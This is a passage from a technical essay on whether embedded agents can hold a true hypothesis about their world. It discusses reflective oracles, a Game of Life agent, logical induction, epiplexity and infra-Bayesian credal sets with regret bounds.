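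The condition is harder to meet when the agent is part of its environment. For an agent outside its environment, we can fix the true environment first and then choose a prior that includes it. But when the agent is inside, the true universe includes the agent's policy, which depends on its prior, so changing the prior to include the truth may change the truth. A suitable prior has to satisfy an equation of the form F(r) = r, like the record in the striped world that had to describe itself correctly.

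Treating its own actions as evidence about the universe can also change which action an agent chooses. Suppose an agent plays the prisoner's dilemma once against an exact copy of itself. Each player gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets 0. An agent that takes its copy's choice as independent of its own will defect, since defecting earns more points whatever the copy does. An agent that knows the copy runs the same program gives no weight to universes in which their choices differ. It expects 3 points from cooperating and 1 from defecting, so it cooperates. Philosophers disagree about whether this reasoning is rational, but the convergence of the forecasts does not depend on the answer.

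To obtain a suitable class of universes, the paper introduces the *reflective universal inductor*. Its oracle takes a history and a number p, and reports whether the agent's own mixture gives the next bit a probability greater than p of being a 1. The mixture averages over programs that may consult this same oracle, so the oracle's answers must again be consistent with their own effects. The paper proves that such an oracle exists for any prior whose weights a program can approximate from below, and that the mixture's forecasts converge to the truth in every universe of the resulting class. It also adapts reflective oracles to the same purpose, with different drawbacks.

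| | Reflective oracle | Reflective universal inductor |
|---|---|---|
| What a query is about | any program that uses the oracle | the agent's own mixture |
| Priors | may differ between agents | the same for all agents |
| Queries per output bit | unlimited | at most a number the program sets beforehand |
| Planning | over an infinite future | a finite number of steps ahead |
| Programs that never finish | their missing probability goes to 0 or 1, arbitrarily | their missing probability adds nothing to the mixture |

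With either device, agents that predict themselves and one another can have a grain of truth. Having one does not ensure good decisions, as with matching pennies. The paper proves that for any set of deterministic policies, however bad, each agent can hold beliefs that make its own policy look optimal and that its experience never contradicts.

### Is such an agent smaller than its world?

The reflective agent is part of its world, and its program can be short, but its memory is unlimited. The second premise of the argument from size, that a part is smaller than the whole, need not hold for unlimited sizes. For example, the even numbers are only some of the whole numbers, yet pairing 2 with 1, 4 with 2, 6 with 3 and so on leaves none over on either side. The limit on the 40-bit agent does not apply either, because it came from counting the possible contents of a finite memory.

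Computing time is harder to judge. The agent that chose between $20 and $15 needed only one query, which is very little work compared with everything else that happens in a world. But the oracle's answer may depend on a calculation that no program can finish. The agent is not small if we count that calculation as its own. If we count it as part of the laws of nature, the agent is small, but everything else in the world can use the oracle in the same way. Either way, the agent and its world are at the same level of computability. The time-limited predictor, by contrast, always needed more steps than it allowed its hypotheses.

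The fourth premise, that the agent must hold each hypothesis worked out in full, also fails. The agent stores a hypothesis as the text of a program and gets the program's probabilities from the oracle, without running the program to the end.

The hypothesis class contains the true observation distribution. It can also contain the true laws, as a program that runs the whole world, including the agent, and prints only what the agent does and observes. If the world has endless coin tosses, the class almost certainly lacks its exact history, as would an outside observer's, because there are far more possible sequences of tosses than programs.

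Fallenstein and colleagues hoped that ideal embedded agents would help separate the effects of limited computing power from those of having no clean boundary with the world. I think these agents do so for realizability. An agent with unlimited computing power but no clean boundary with its world can have a true hypothesis about that world, so being part of the world is not enough to rule one out. Any proof that realizability fails has to assume some further limit on the agent.

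The counterexample is seriously limited because its agent is uncomputable, and a world with computable laws cannot run such an agent. The agent can be embedded only in worlds whose laws supply the oracle, and nobody has evidence that the laws of our world do. If several agents share the world, they must also share one oracle. Wyeth and colleagues consider this assumption critical and hard to justify, although they speculate that it might be reasonable for members of a common culture or parts of a single mind.

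A real agent could run the staged search for a limited time and use its latest guesses in place of the oracle. But at any stage it would have answers to only finitely many queries, and it could not know which answers would later change. The convergence theorems do not cover such an agent. Wyeth and Hutter call the reliance on unlimited computation a serious limitation and add that it leaves unclear how reflective AIXI would treat self-improvement. An agent with unlimited computing power has no reason to rebuild its hardware to think faster, as a real embedded agent might.

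## An agent in the Game of Life that knows the rules

An agent in a world with computable laws has no oracle to supply the probabilities of its hypotheses, so it has to calculate them. This is a problem for the *simple-laws reply*, a natural answer to the argument from size. On this reply, the world's state may be far too big to fit inside the agent, but the laws may be short, and an agent that knows them already has a true hypothesis. A commenter on MIRI's *Embedded World-Models* gave a reason to expect short descriptions. Most possible strings of bits look like noise, but photographs and sound recordings do not, because the universe has structure.

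Conway's Game of Life is a good test of the reply. Its rules are extremely short, but patterns in it can run any program, so an agent could in principle exist inside it.

### A short rule and a long grid

The world is a grid of square cells, each live or dead. A cell's neighbours are the eight cells adjacent to it, including the diagonal ones. At every tick, all the cells update at once. A live cell with two or three live neighbours stays live, a dead cell with exactly three live neighbours becomes live, and every other cell is dead at the next tick.

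The rule takes account of only two things, the cell's own state and the number of its live neighbours. That makes 2 × 9 = 18 cases, and one bit per case gives the cell's next state:

| Live neighbours | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dead cell | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Live cell | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

There are 2^18 = 262,144 rules of this form, and these 18 bits specify Life's. A format that also covered rules depending on how the neighbours are arranged would need 512 bits, which is still very little.

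The state of a Life grid can take far more bits to describe than the rules. Suppose a grid has 1,000 by 1,000 cells and its edges join up, so that a pattern leaving on the right comes back on the left. If coin tosses set the starting cells, the starting state contains a million bits. A typical grid of this kind has no short description like the 40-bit record that held the whole striped row. A computer made of Life patterns would probably need a larger grid, whose state would typically take even more bits to describe.

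The agent can do without one. It can hold the hypothesis that each starting cell was live or dead with equal probability and that Life's rule did the rest. Once the hypothesis also specifies which cells the agent reads, it gives a probability to every possible series of readings:

P(readings) = (number of starting grids that would produce them) / 2^1,000,000.

If coin tosses did set the start, this is the true observation distribution, and the program that defines it doesn't list any grids. Realizability therefore holds in the sense the convergence theorems require. The true laws are also in the hypothesis class. No short hypothesis specifies the exact history, but this one gives it a tiny positive probability, as the fair-coin prior did for the sixty cells around the 40-bit agent.

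### Where the agent is and what it reads

To derive readings from the grid, the hypothesis must also include the agent in the starting grid, since a purely random grid of this size will almost never contain one. It therefore fixes the cells of one block to the agent's pattern and leaves the others to chance. That pattern may be long, but the agent doesn't need a second copy of it, for the same reason that a quine can print its own code without containing a second copy.

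Suppose the agent reads one nearby cell every 100 ticks. The additional details are then quite cheap:

| What the hypothesis specifies | Bits |
|---|---|
| The rule | 18 |
| The agent's position in the grid | 20 |
| The sensor cell's position relative to the agent | 20 |
| The number of ticks between readings | 7 |

The last two entries amount to a simple bridge hypothesis, a hypothesis about which physical events are the agent's observations. All the entries total 65 bits. If the agent gives equal weight to every combination, the true one has a prior weight of 2^−65, and the agent's forecasts would lose at most 65 bits more than forecasts from the true distribution.

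In this world, the limit is really 45 bits. The grid has no edges and is equally random everywhere outside the agent, so moving the agent and its sensor together doesn't change any of the probabilities. The 2^20 hypotheses that differ only in the agent's position therefore all give the same forecasts, and their weights are added together. Position would matter if the grid had a landmark, such as a large empty region on one side.

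The simple-laws reply therefore works as far as storage is concerned. An agent made of 10,000 cells takes up one percent of this grid and could easily store 65 bits.

### From the rule to a forecast

Storing the hypothesis is much easier than finding out what it predicts. A cell's next state depends on a 3 × 3 block of cells, its state two ticks ahead depends on a 5 × 5 block, and its state k ticks ahead depends on a block 2k + 1 cells wide. Lewandowski and colleagues use Life to illustrate this growth.

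For one tick, we can do the sum by hand. Of the 512 possible patterns in a 3 × 3 block, 56 have a dead centre with three live neighbours, 56 have a live centre with three, and 28 have a live centre with two. These 140 patterns leave the centre live, so its probability of being live is 140/512, or about 0.27. The same method soon becomes hopeless:

| Ticks ahead | Cells that matter | Starting patterns to check |
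|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 512 |
| 2 | 25 | about 34 million |
| 3 | 49 | about 563 trillion |
| 10 | 441 | a number with 133 digits |
| 100 | 201 × 201 = 40,401 | 2^40,401, a number with 12,162 digits |

Some of these cells may belong to the agent, and the hypothesis fixes the agent's starting pattern. But even if half of the cells belonged to the agent, the other half could still start in about 2^20,000 different patterns.

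The calculation is long because the agent doesn't know the starting grid. For a single known start, working out the cell's state after 100 ticks takes 1² + 3² + 5² + … + 199² = 1,333,300 cell updates, which an ordinary computer can do in a fraction of a second. (An agent made of Life cells would need many ticks to simulate each tick, so its answer would come too late.) The agent can store a hypothesis that leaves the grid to chance, but evaluating it exactly would take far too much computation. Listing the grid in the hypothesis would shorten the calculation, but the list is too big to store.

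The agent could settle for an estimate. If it draws 10,000 random starts and runs each one forward, the share that leave the cell live will usually be within one percentage point of the true probability. The runs take about 13 billion updates in total. This works for the first reading, but later forecasts have to take the earlier readings into account, so the agent can use only the starts that reproduce the whole record. If each reading rules out half the remaining starts, only about one in a trillion still fits after 40 readings.

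There may be cleverer methods, but an experiment by Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, suggests that real learners can also need a lot of computing to deal with hidden starting cells. They used *rule 30*, a one-dimensional relative of Life in which each cell's next state depends on its current state and those of its two neighbours. They ran random rows of 32 cells for four ticks, hid the first h starting cells, and trained language models to predict the final row from the other starting cells. The models' loss fell to h bits, which corresponds to 2^h equally likely starts. But the computing needed to reach that loss grew exponentially with h, as it would if the models were trying every possible start and ruling out those that conflicted with the output so far.

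The program that generated the data didn't have to do this work, because it had the hidden cells from the start. Finzi and colleagues compare this to a murder mystery, an example they take from the AI researcher Ilya Sutskever. The writer can pick the murderer first and then invent the clues, but a reader has to infer the murderer from the clues.

Cryptography provides a more extreme case. A *pseudorandom generator* is a program that turns a short random seed into a much longer string. No reasonably fast method can distinguish that string from coin tosses by more than a negligible margin. Cryptographers conjecture that such programs exist. Suppose an agent's observations come from a generator it knows, with a 128-bit seed it doesn't know. The hypothesis that this generator is running on a random seed is short and true. With unlimited computing time, a learner using this hypothesis would lose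 at most 128 bits in total. With realistic computing time, it would keep losing about one bit per observation, which is no better than forecasting a fair coin.

### A true hypothesis that Bayes' rule cannot score

Updating a hypothesis by Bayes' rule requires the probability of the observation under that hypothesis. Suppose the agent in the grid compares the true hypothesis with a cruder one, under which each reading independently has a 3 percent chance of being live. The agent's first 40 readings are all dead. Under the crude hypothesis, the probability of this record is 0.97^40, or about 0.30. The record also has a definite probability under the true hypothesis, but the agent cannot find out what it is, so it doesn't know whether to raise or lower the true hypothesis's weight.

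Demski and Garrabrant compare this to not knowing where to put the weights on a pair of scales. They warn that if you put weights on both sides and removed one whenever a proof ruled it out, your beliefs would oscillate forever.

The agent could still learn the rules if it had a better sensor, such as one that showed it a 3 × 3 block at one tick and the centre cell at the next. Each pair of readings would test one of the 18 entries in the table, and each new entry would eliminate half of the remaining rules. Once all 18 had come up, only Life's rule would be left. In a random grid, the rarest entries, such as a live cell with eight live neighbours, come up about once in 512 blocks. Bayes' rule works well here because each candidate rule gives a definite prediction with almost no calculation.

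An agent that learned the rules in this way would be certain of the laws but unable to calculate the probability of its next reading, 100 ticks later. Demski and Garrabrant concede that a small agent like this "might know the true physics and initial conditions" but can infer the consequences only roughly. They add that this is not what it usually means for a Bayesian to know something, because a Bayesian knows all the consequences of its beliefs.

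If having a hypothesis only means being able to store it, a small agent can have a true one, and the argument from size fails. If the agent must also work the hypothesis out in full, as the fourth premise requires, the agent in the grid doesn't have a true hypothesis because it lacks computing time, not memory. An observer outside the grid with the same computer and the same single sensor would have the same limitation.

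### Two ways of not knowing

Logical uncertainty is uncertainty about what follows from one's beliefs. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) distinguishes it from ordinary uncertainty using the example of a computer whose program we know. We might be unsure of the output because the input came from a coin toss we didn't see, and looking at the coin would remove that uncertainty. Or we might know the input but not have worked through the program, which might calculate whether the 87,653rd decimal digit of π is odd or even. This second uncertainty is logical, and we can remove it only by thinking more.

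The agent in the grid has both kinds of uncertainty. It doesn't know the starting cells, and it doesn't know what fraction of all possible starts would make its next reading live. That fraction is a fixed number, like a digit of π, and a very long calculation would settle it without any observation of the grid.

Standard probability theory does not allow the second kind. It requires that if A implies B, then B is at least as probable as A. In logic, every mathematical truth follows from any statement, including 1 + 1 = 2. So a perfect Bayesian must be at least as sure of every true statement about the digits of π as it is that 1 + 1 = 2. Garrabrant and colleagues trace recognition of this problem back at least to the statistician I. J. Good in 1950.

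### Why a computable prior over mathematics is always wrong somewhere

An agent that tried to learn mathematics as it learns about the world would start with a prior over the ways in which all mathematical statements could be true or false, and update it on everything it proves. If a program must be able to calculate this prior, the prior cannot agree with everything that follows from the axioms.

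To see why, suppose there were a computable prior that obeyed the laws of probability, with probability 1 for every provable statement of arithmetic and 0 for every refutable one. We could then go through all the statements in order and choose whether to accept or reject each one:

1. Calculate the probability that all the choices so far are right and the statement is true.
2. Calculate the probability that all the choices so far are right and the statement is false.
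3. Keep improving the precision until one of the two is clearly above zero, and make that choice.

Step 3 always succeeds because the choices so far have a positive probability, which is the sum of the probabilities of the two cases. The procedure would therefore settle every statement of arithmetic without contradicting a proof. Gödel's first incompleteness theorem, in its standard modern form, implies that no program can do this, so the prior we started with cannot exist.

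Every computable prior therefore conflicts with the axioms somewhere, and Demski and Garrabrant conclude that no such prior contains "a single correct hypothesis". They write that as an agent conditions such a prior on more and more true mathematics, the agent's beliefs swing wildly instead of approaching reasonable estimates.

This is a real failure of realizability, but it has little to do with being part of a world. Demski and Garrabrant connect the two by saying that the tree of logical implications will outgrow any container, but it would also outgrow a computer outside the universe. Gödel's theorem doesn't prevent any particular forecast in the grid either, since a program could eventually finish a finite sum over 2^40,401 patterns. The theorem applies to all statements of arithmetic at once, including those about whether a pattern on an unlimited grid will ever die out.

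### A market in mathematical statements

Garrabrant and colleagues propose a standard that a reasoner can meet without having a correct hypothesis. It treats the reasoner's probabilities as prices. Every mathematical statement has a share that pays $1 if the statement is true and nothing if it is false, so a price of 30 cents is a probability of 30 percent. A slow *deductive process* publishes proven theorems day by day, and traders buy and sell shares at the reasoner's prices. Each trader is a strategy that a program can compute in *polynomial time*, meaning the time needed on day n grows no faster than some fixed power of n.

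A trader *exploits* the market if, across all the outcomes that the published theorems still allow, its potential gains grow without limit while its potential losses stay bounded. A *logical inductor* is a reasoner whose prices no such trader can exploit.

The main theorem is that a computable logical inductor exists. On each day n, the algorithm pools a growing list of traders into one firm, giving each trader a limited budget. It then searches for prices at which the firm can gain at most 2^−n dollars that day, whichever statements turn out to be true. The firm's gains over all days therefore add up to less than $1, so it cannot exploit the market. No trader on the list can exploit the market either, because the firm would receive a fixed share of that trader's unlimited gains.

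Suitable prices always exist because the traders' orders have to change continuously as prices change. Without this condition, there might be no stable price, just as the mapmaker could not draw a correct map when the builders always contradicted it. For example, if traders could buy the statement "the price of this statement today is below 50 cents" at any price below 50 cents and sell it at any price from 50 cents upwards, no price would be stable.

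*Betting on what is neither verifiable nor falsifiable* (2024) calls the method the "crown jewel" of research on logical uncertainty. It also points out that the prices are more than estimates of whether a proof exists, because statements that nobody can prove or refute can also have prices above zero.

Take a simple starting pattern on an unlimited Life grid, and for each n consider the statement that a certain cell is live after 2^n ticks. The fiftieth statement takes one line to write, but checking it directly means simulating about 10^15 ticks. Suppose all the statements are true and each has a proof, however long. Then the price of the nth statement on day n is guaranteed to approach $1, even if the proof won't appear until much later. Otherwise, a trader could keep buying shares cheaply, wait for the proofs and make an unlimited profit.

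Suppose instead that 3 percent of the statements are true, with no pattern that any fast trader could use. The price of each new statement then approaches 3 cents. Prices also become logically consistent in the limit. Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2017), in *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience*, add that logical inductors learn about the physical world, "given enough time to think".

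### What logical induction leaves open

None of these guarantees comes with a deadline that a program could calculate. Suppose a program could calculate, for every provable statement and every level below $1, a day after which the statement's price would stay above that level. It could then determine whether any given statement is provable by searching for a proof and, at the same time, for a day after one of these deadlines when the price was too low. One of the two searches would always succeed, because the price of an unprovable statement never approaches $1. But no program can determine which statements are provable.

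One can also replace a logical inductor's prices on any finite number of days with nonsense, and it will still be a logical inductor. So the agent in the grid can't use the criterion to judge how good its price is on any particular day.

The 2016 paper lists other gaps. The algorithm's effort can't be directed to one question, such as the next reading. The algorithm also isn't guaranteed to reason sensibly about what would follow if a false mathematical statement were true. An agent may need such reasoning to compare actions, since its own program will in fact take only one of them. Garrabrant and colleagues describe the running time as "abysmal" and offer the algorithm as a theoretical ideal, like Solomonoff induction, rather than for practical use.

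Logical induction does not restore realizability either, because the traders are not hypotheses about the world. If a statement and its negation together cost only 90 cents, a trader can profit by buying both without knowing what the statement is about. The reasoner's prices end up good relative to what any fast trader could notice, much as a Bayesian's forecasts are good relative to any hypothesis in its class.

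A commenter on *Embedded World-Models* doubts that theories of this kind can guide an agent inside the world at all. In effect, the ideal reasoner searches through every practical strategy and follows the best ones, but the search is not practical. Any agent that someone could build is one of the strategies it searches through. According to the commenter, a strong chess player does not even approximately follow the rule "consult every chess player and weight their moves by past success".

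Another commenter replied that searching all possible chess games is equally impractical, but that searching a few moves ahead and estimating the rest works well. The first commenter answered that an ideal can be cut short in many ways, some good and some bad. For example, many infinite series converge to π, but some are much more accurate than others after ten terms, and their shared limit does not explain the difference. This seems right, so logical induction gives the agent in the grid little practical help. But the existence of a logical inductor still shows that a computable reasoner can meet a demanding standard without having a correct hypothesis about mathematics.

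### What a limited learner uses instead

An agent that cannot work out the consequences of the rule may still find other regularities. A *glider* is a pattern of five live cells that moves one cell diagonally every four ticks. The agent can forecast where a lone glider will be in 100 ticks by adding or subtracting 25 for each coordinate. Running the rule would give the same answer but require many cell updates.

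Finzi and colleagues describe this strategy in general terms. An observer without the time to run Life forward can learn to recognize its common objects, and can learn how fast they move and what happens when they collide. *Epiplexity* is their term for the amount of structure that an observer with limited computing power can extract from data. Among the models that fit within that limit, they find the one that minimizes the combined length of the model and the data described using it. The epiplexity is the length of that model.

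A list of objects and collisions is much longer than Life's rule and is generally incomplete. Finzi and colleagues expect the best feasible list to keep growing with the size of the grid, although they have not proved this for Life. An agent short of computing time may therefore need more memory for its best usable hypothesis than for the true laws. This is almost the reverse of the argument from size, in which the true hypothesis doesn't fit in the agent.

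They found some evidence for this trade-off with *rule 54*, another one-dimensional relative of Life, which produces glider-like patterns. One kind of model predicted the final row directly, while another worked out the intermediate rows first, so it could learn to apply the rule repeatedly. With little computing power, the direct model did better, and the structure it learned became more complex as its computing power increased. Beyond a certain threshold, the step-by-step model suddenly did better, probably because it had learned the short rule, and the best model became much simpler.

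This result suggests that more computing power can make it possible to find a simple truth. But Finzi and colleagues regard the experiment as unusual because the brute-force solution was feasible. With natural data and realistic computing budgets, they expect more computing power to reveal more structure, not less.

### The laws of our own world

The simple-laws reply works for our universe only if the true laws are in the agent's hypothesis class. Soares observes that the Standard Model, the leading theory of particle physics, seems to be computable to any finite precision. If so, the class of all computable laws contains hypotheses that match the Standard Model as closely as anyone could measure.

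But Soares also points out that reality once looked Newtonian, and therefore argues that a theory of learning should not take present-day physics for granted. Soares asks which set of possible worlds is certain to contain the real one, and nobody knows the answer. A learner in 1850 that considered only Newtonian worlds would have excluded the true laws even if they were short enough for it to represent, so a bigger computer would not have helped. The reply also needs the starting state to be simple, or at least random in a simple way. Coin tosses provide this in the Life example, but for the universe it is a further assumption.

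Even if the true laws are computable, an agent may never have considered them. Garrabrant and colleagues illustrate this with the orbit of Mercury. Astronomers knew that it did not quite fit Newton's equations, but they had no good explanation until Einstein developed general relativity. An ideal Bayesian would have had Einstein's theory among its hypotheses from the start, so the anomaly would have counted in the theory's favour as soon as astronomers measured it. Real scientists had to invent the theory before they could count the anomaly as evidence for it. Logical inductors "invent" theories only by going through every fast method of finding patterns, so we can learn little from them about how to invent theories well.

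The strongest objection to the reply is the amount of computation needed to predict anything from the rules. Finzi and colleagues accept that, with vastly more computing power, much simpler programs might model natural data by simulating the basic laws of physics. But they think such programs are probably "inaccessible to any physically realizable observer". They don't prove this, but the Life calculation makes it easy to believe. Life's rules take only 18 bits to state, yet forecasting one cell from them by brute force is already out of reach, and the laws of physics are more complicated.

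Being inside the world is not the main obstacle, because a computer outside it with the same processor and measurements also couldn't predict tomorrow's weather by tracking every particle in the atmosphere.

For the same reason, a false law can be more useful than a true one. Newton's laws are wrong about Mercury's orbit, but astronomers can use them to predict eclipses from a few numbers for each planet and moon. An exact law of particles would not help an astronomer who had to apply it separately to each of the roughly 10^57 particles in the Sun.

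## A learner whose hypotheses describe only part of the world

Astronomers can use Newton's laws to predict an eclipse without predicting the weather that day. An ordinary Bayesian hypothesis can't leave the weather out, because it has to give a probability to everything the learner might observe. Infra-Bayesianism, which Kosoy and Alexander Appel introduced in 2020, drops this requirement. Kosoy explains in AXRP's *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy* (2022) that they devised it to deal with non-realizability in reinforcement learning. In *Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence*, written under the names Diffractor and Vanessa, they propose replacing the assumption that the environment is easy to compute with the weaker assumption that it has some easily computed properties an agent can exploit.

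An example of such a property is "every even-numbered bit is 0, and the odd ones may be anything".

### Credal sets and the worst case

In infra-Bayesianism, the even-bits hypothesis is the set of all probability distributions over bit sequences that make each even bit 0 with certainty. In one of these distributions the odd bits are fair coin tosses, in another they are the binary digits of π, and in a third they are all 1. The agent gives no probabilities to the distributions within the set, so it has no opinion about the odd bits.

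A *credal set* is a set of this kind that is also closed and convex. Convex means that if the set contains two distributions, it contains every mixture of them, such as the one that follows either with probability 1/2. Closed means that it contains the limit of any series of its members that converges. These conditions cost nothing in practice, because adding the missing mixtures and limits to a set doesn't change its worst case, and the agent's decisions depend only on the worst case:

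value of an action = the lowest expected reward it has under any distribution in the set.

The agent takes the action with the highest value. Suppose that at each turn it can guess the next bit or pass. A right guess earns 1 point, a wrong guess earns nothing, and passing earns half a point. On even turns, guessing 0 is worth 1. On odd turns, each guess is worth 0 because some distribution in the set makes that guess wrong, so the agent passes. It is certain to earn 750 points in 1,000 turns.

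In the thesis *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* (2024; shorter version in the Journal of Machine Learning Research, 2025), Kosoy compares this rule with how people bet. One urn holds 50 red and 50 black balls. Another holds 100 red and black balls in unknown proportions. People will usually pay less for a bet on the second urn than on the first, whichever colour they bet on. A Bayesian who cares only about money wouldn't do this, because the values of a bet that pays $100 on red and a bet that pays $100 on black must add up to $100 for each urn. An agent whose credal set allows any chance of red from 40 to 60 percent values each bet on the second urn at $40. The rule therefore fits some human behaviour, but this doesn't show that the behaviour is wise.

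The even-bits hypothesis is short and true whatever produces the odd bits, even if the source is a computer far larger than the agent or the belief-reading machine whose output no ordinary learner's prior contained. The agent's hypothesis class need not contain the exact history, the true laws or the true observation distribution as a separate hypothesis. The true observation distribution is one member of the credal set, and the agent never has to find out which.

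### Omega's bet

A thought experiment in *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment* shows what an agent can lose by assuming too much. Omega, a powerful predictor, chooses one of two yes-or-no questions to ask the agent. The answers are independent, and each is equally likely to be yes or no. The agent can bet on yes, bet on no or decline, and a bet wins $1.10 or loses $1.

Bob is a Bayesian who assumes that Omega's choice has nothing to do with the answers. He expects to gain 0.5 × 1.1 − 0.5 × 1 = 0.05 dollars per round, so he bets. But Omega knows the answers and can predict what Bob will say. If Bob would say yes to both questions, the possibilities are:

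| True answers | Question Omega asks | Bob's result |
|---|---|---|
| yes, yes | either | +1.1 |
| yes, no | the second | −1 |
| no, yes | the first | −1 |
| no, no | either | −1 |

The four cases are equally likely, so Bob's true expected payoff is 0.25 × 1.1 − 0.75 × 1 = −0.475 dollars per round. Any other pair of answers gives the same result. Gelb calls this a Dutch book, which is a set of bets that look fair but guarantee a loss. Bob does, however, win one round in four.

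Ingrid is an infra-Bayesian. In her credal set, the answers are also fair, but Omega's choice can depend on them in any way. Whatever bets she makes, some distribution in the set gives an expected loss of 0.475. Declining is worth 0, so she declines. If Omega were choosing at random, she would be giving up 5 cents a round.

Ingrid has a better option if she can toss a coin whose outcome Omega can't foresee. She would then be right half the time whichever question Omega asked, and would expect to gain 5 cents under every distribution in her set, so by the same worst-case rule she would bet. Kosoy points out that, with credal sets, a random choice can be strictly better than every fixed one, which is never the case for a Bayesian.

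Gelb concludes that Bob must either accept an odd causal connection between his answers and the questions or keep losing. But Bob could accept one without losing much. If his prior also included the hypothesis "my bets lose three times in four", with a millionth of the weight of his original assumption, each round would shift the evidence towards it by about 0.19 bits on average. It would catch up with the original assumption after roughly 106 rounds, by which time Bob would have lost about $50. The hypothesis he lacks fits in one sentence, and a larger memory would not supply it. Ingrid has the advantage of not needing to think of this connection beforehand.

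### Keeping a plan after new evidence

Updating a set of distributions is harder than updating one, because the obvious method, applying Bayes' rule to each member separately, can make an agent abandon a good plan.

Diffractor and Vanessa describe an agent that sees a fair coin land and then says "heads" or "tails". It considers two possible worlds and gives them no probabilities. In the first, it earns 1 for naming the side that landed up and 0 otherwise. In the second, it earns 0.5 whatever it says if the coin lands tails, but if the coin lands heads it earns 1 for saying "tails" and 0 for saying "heads". Saying "tails" when the coin lands tails is clearly best. Before the toss, the agent can compare two plans for the other case:

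| If the coin lands heads | Expected reward in the first world | Expected reward in the second world | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| say "heads" | 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| say "tails" | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.5 |

The agent should plan to say "tails" however the coin lands. Now the coin lands heads, which was equally likely in both worlds. If the agent considers only future reward, each word earns 1 in one world and 0 in the other, so the two words tie and the agent no longer has a reason to keep to the plan.

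To avoid this, the agent has to record what each world would have contributed if the coin had landed tails, which is 0.5 in the first world and 0.25 in the second. With these amounts added, the comparison is the same as before the toss. The full theory therefore uses sets of distributions that carry such extra terms. Credal sets are the simplest case, and they are enough for the theorems about repeated decisions below.

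### Hypotheses that can be true together

Ordinary Bayesian hypotheses compete on their forecasts of everything, so one can lose because of matters it knows nothing about. Take the sequence 1, 0, 1, 0 and so on, and a learner with two hypotheses, equally likely at first:

- even bits are always 0, and odd bits are fair coin tosses;
- odd bits are always 1, and each even bit has a 60 percent chance of being 0.

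For each pair of bits, the first hypothesis has a log loss of 1 bit and the second has a log loss of log2(1/0.6), or about 0.74 bits. After 100 pairs, the second is about 80 million times as probable as the first. The learner then keeps giving each even bit a 60 percent chance of being 0, even though the first hypothesis has correctly predicted every even bit with certainty.

A learner with a broad class of hypotheses can learn a pattern in part of its world even when none of its hypotheses is true of the whole. *Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism* (Matolcsi, 2023) discusses a 2011 example by Lattimore, Hutter and Gavane. If every even bit of a sequence is 0, a suitably rescaled version of Solomonoff's predictor becomes almost certain of the even bits, even when the odd bits follow no computable pattern. No computer can run this predictor, however. According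 to Matolcsi, it was still unknown in 2023 whether it would also learn the right probability if each even bit were only likely to be 0.

With credal sets, the learner can instead hold "even bits are 0" and "odd bits are 1" as two separate hypotheses, both true. Appel and Kosoy (2025), in *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making*, define truth so that several models can be true at once. Each model assigns every action a credal set of distributions over the next observation. A model is true if, at every turn and after any history, the actual distribution of the next observation lies in the set for the action taken.

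The hypothesis "anything may happen" is true in every world, so a class that contains it always satisfies realizability in this new sense. But in the guessing game, that hypothesis guarantees only the half point per turn that the agent could earn by passing. The even-bits hypothesis guarantees 0.75, and a complete description of the sequence would guarantee 1. Since having a true hypothesis is trivial, it is more useful to ask how informative the agent's true hypotheses are.

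Appel and Kosoy write that the realizability assumption becomes "much weaker and more realistic" in their framework. This is accurate, but they still make the assumption. If the class contains no informative hypothesis that is true, their theorems guarantee nothing of interest. They give up the fifth premise of the argument from size, which requires an exact model of the world to be in the class. A true partial description can be far smaller than the world, so the argument doesn't exclude it.

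### What the theorems guarantee

The theorems measure a learner by its *regret*. For a true model M and T rounds,

regret = T × (the best reward per round that M guarantees) − (the expected reward the learner earns).

In the guessing game, the even-bits hypothesis guarantees 750 points in 1,000 turns. A learner with an expected score of 730 has a regret of 20. If the odd bits are easy to guess and its expected score is 900, its regret is −150. An ordinary regret bound would compare the learner with someone who knew the whole sequence and earned 1,000. Kosoy acknowledges that the comparison with 750 is weaker because it rests on a weaker assumption.

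Kosoy's thesis concerns *bandits*, problems in which an agent repeatedly chooses among options, such as slot machines, and learns from the results. In the usual versions, either each option has a fixed distribution of rewards, or rewards can change arbitrarily but must depend on the choice in some regular way. Kosoy instead gives each option a fixed but unknown credal set of outcomes. One example is setting the traffic lights in a small city where people drive to the beach or the cinema. The average total number of trips is constant, but the split between the two depends on the weather, the films and possibly the lights themselves. The learner has to estimate the total trips and the traffic on one other road, and assumes the worst possible split.

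Kosoy gives an algorithm for classes of this kind, in which each hypothesis restricts the outcome probabilities by linear equations. Its regret grows roughly as the square root of the number of rounds, so with 100 times as many rounds, the total regret is about ten times as large and the average regret per round is about a tenth as large.

Appel and Kosoy extend the theory to general hypothesis classes. Their learner forms its forecasts through a *prediction market*, an idea they take partly from work on logical induction. Each hypothesis has a bettor that reliably profits if the hypothesis is true and the market's forecast is far from the hypothesis's credal set. Another bettor profits if the market overestimates the reward. The algorithm sets the forecasts so that the bettors' total wealth stays the same whatever happens. No bettor's wealth can exceed that total, so the forecasts can't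 stay far from a true hypothesis.

For a finite class of N hypotheses, the squared distances between the forecasts and any true hypothesis sum to at most ln(2N/δ), except with probability δ. With a million hypotheses and δ = 1 percent, the limit is about 19. A forecast that gives an even bit only a 50 percent chance of being 0 has a squared distance of 1 − √0.5, or about 0.29, from the even-bits hypothesis. So with 99 percent probability, the learner makes a forecast that bad or worse at most 65 times, however long the sequence and whatever the odd bits are. The Bayesian with two hypotheses, by contrast, gave every even bit a 60 percent chance of being 0 and never improved.

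Good forecasts don't ensure good choices. The learner also has to choose actions that either earn high reward or help it tell its hypotheses apart, and Appel and Kosoy define a coefficient that measures how hard this is for a given class of hypotheses. If the coefficient falls fast enough as forecasts improve, and the forecasts can be learned, average regret goes to zero. If it falls too slowly, total regret over T rounds grows at least as fast as T^a under any algorithm, for some fixed a between 0 and 1. The bounds are not tight. In one case the upper bound grows as T^(3/4) and the lower bound as T^(1/2).

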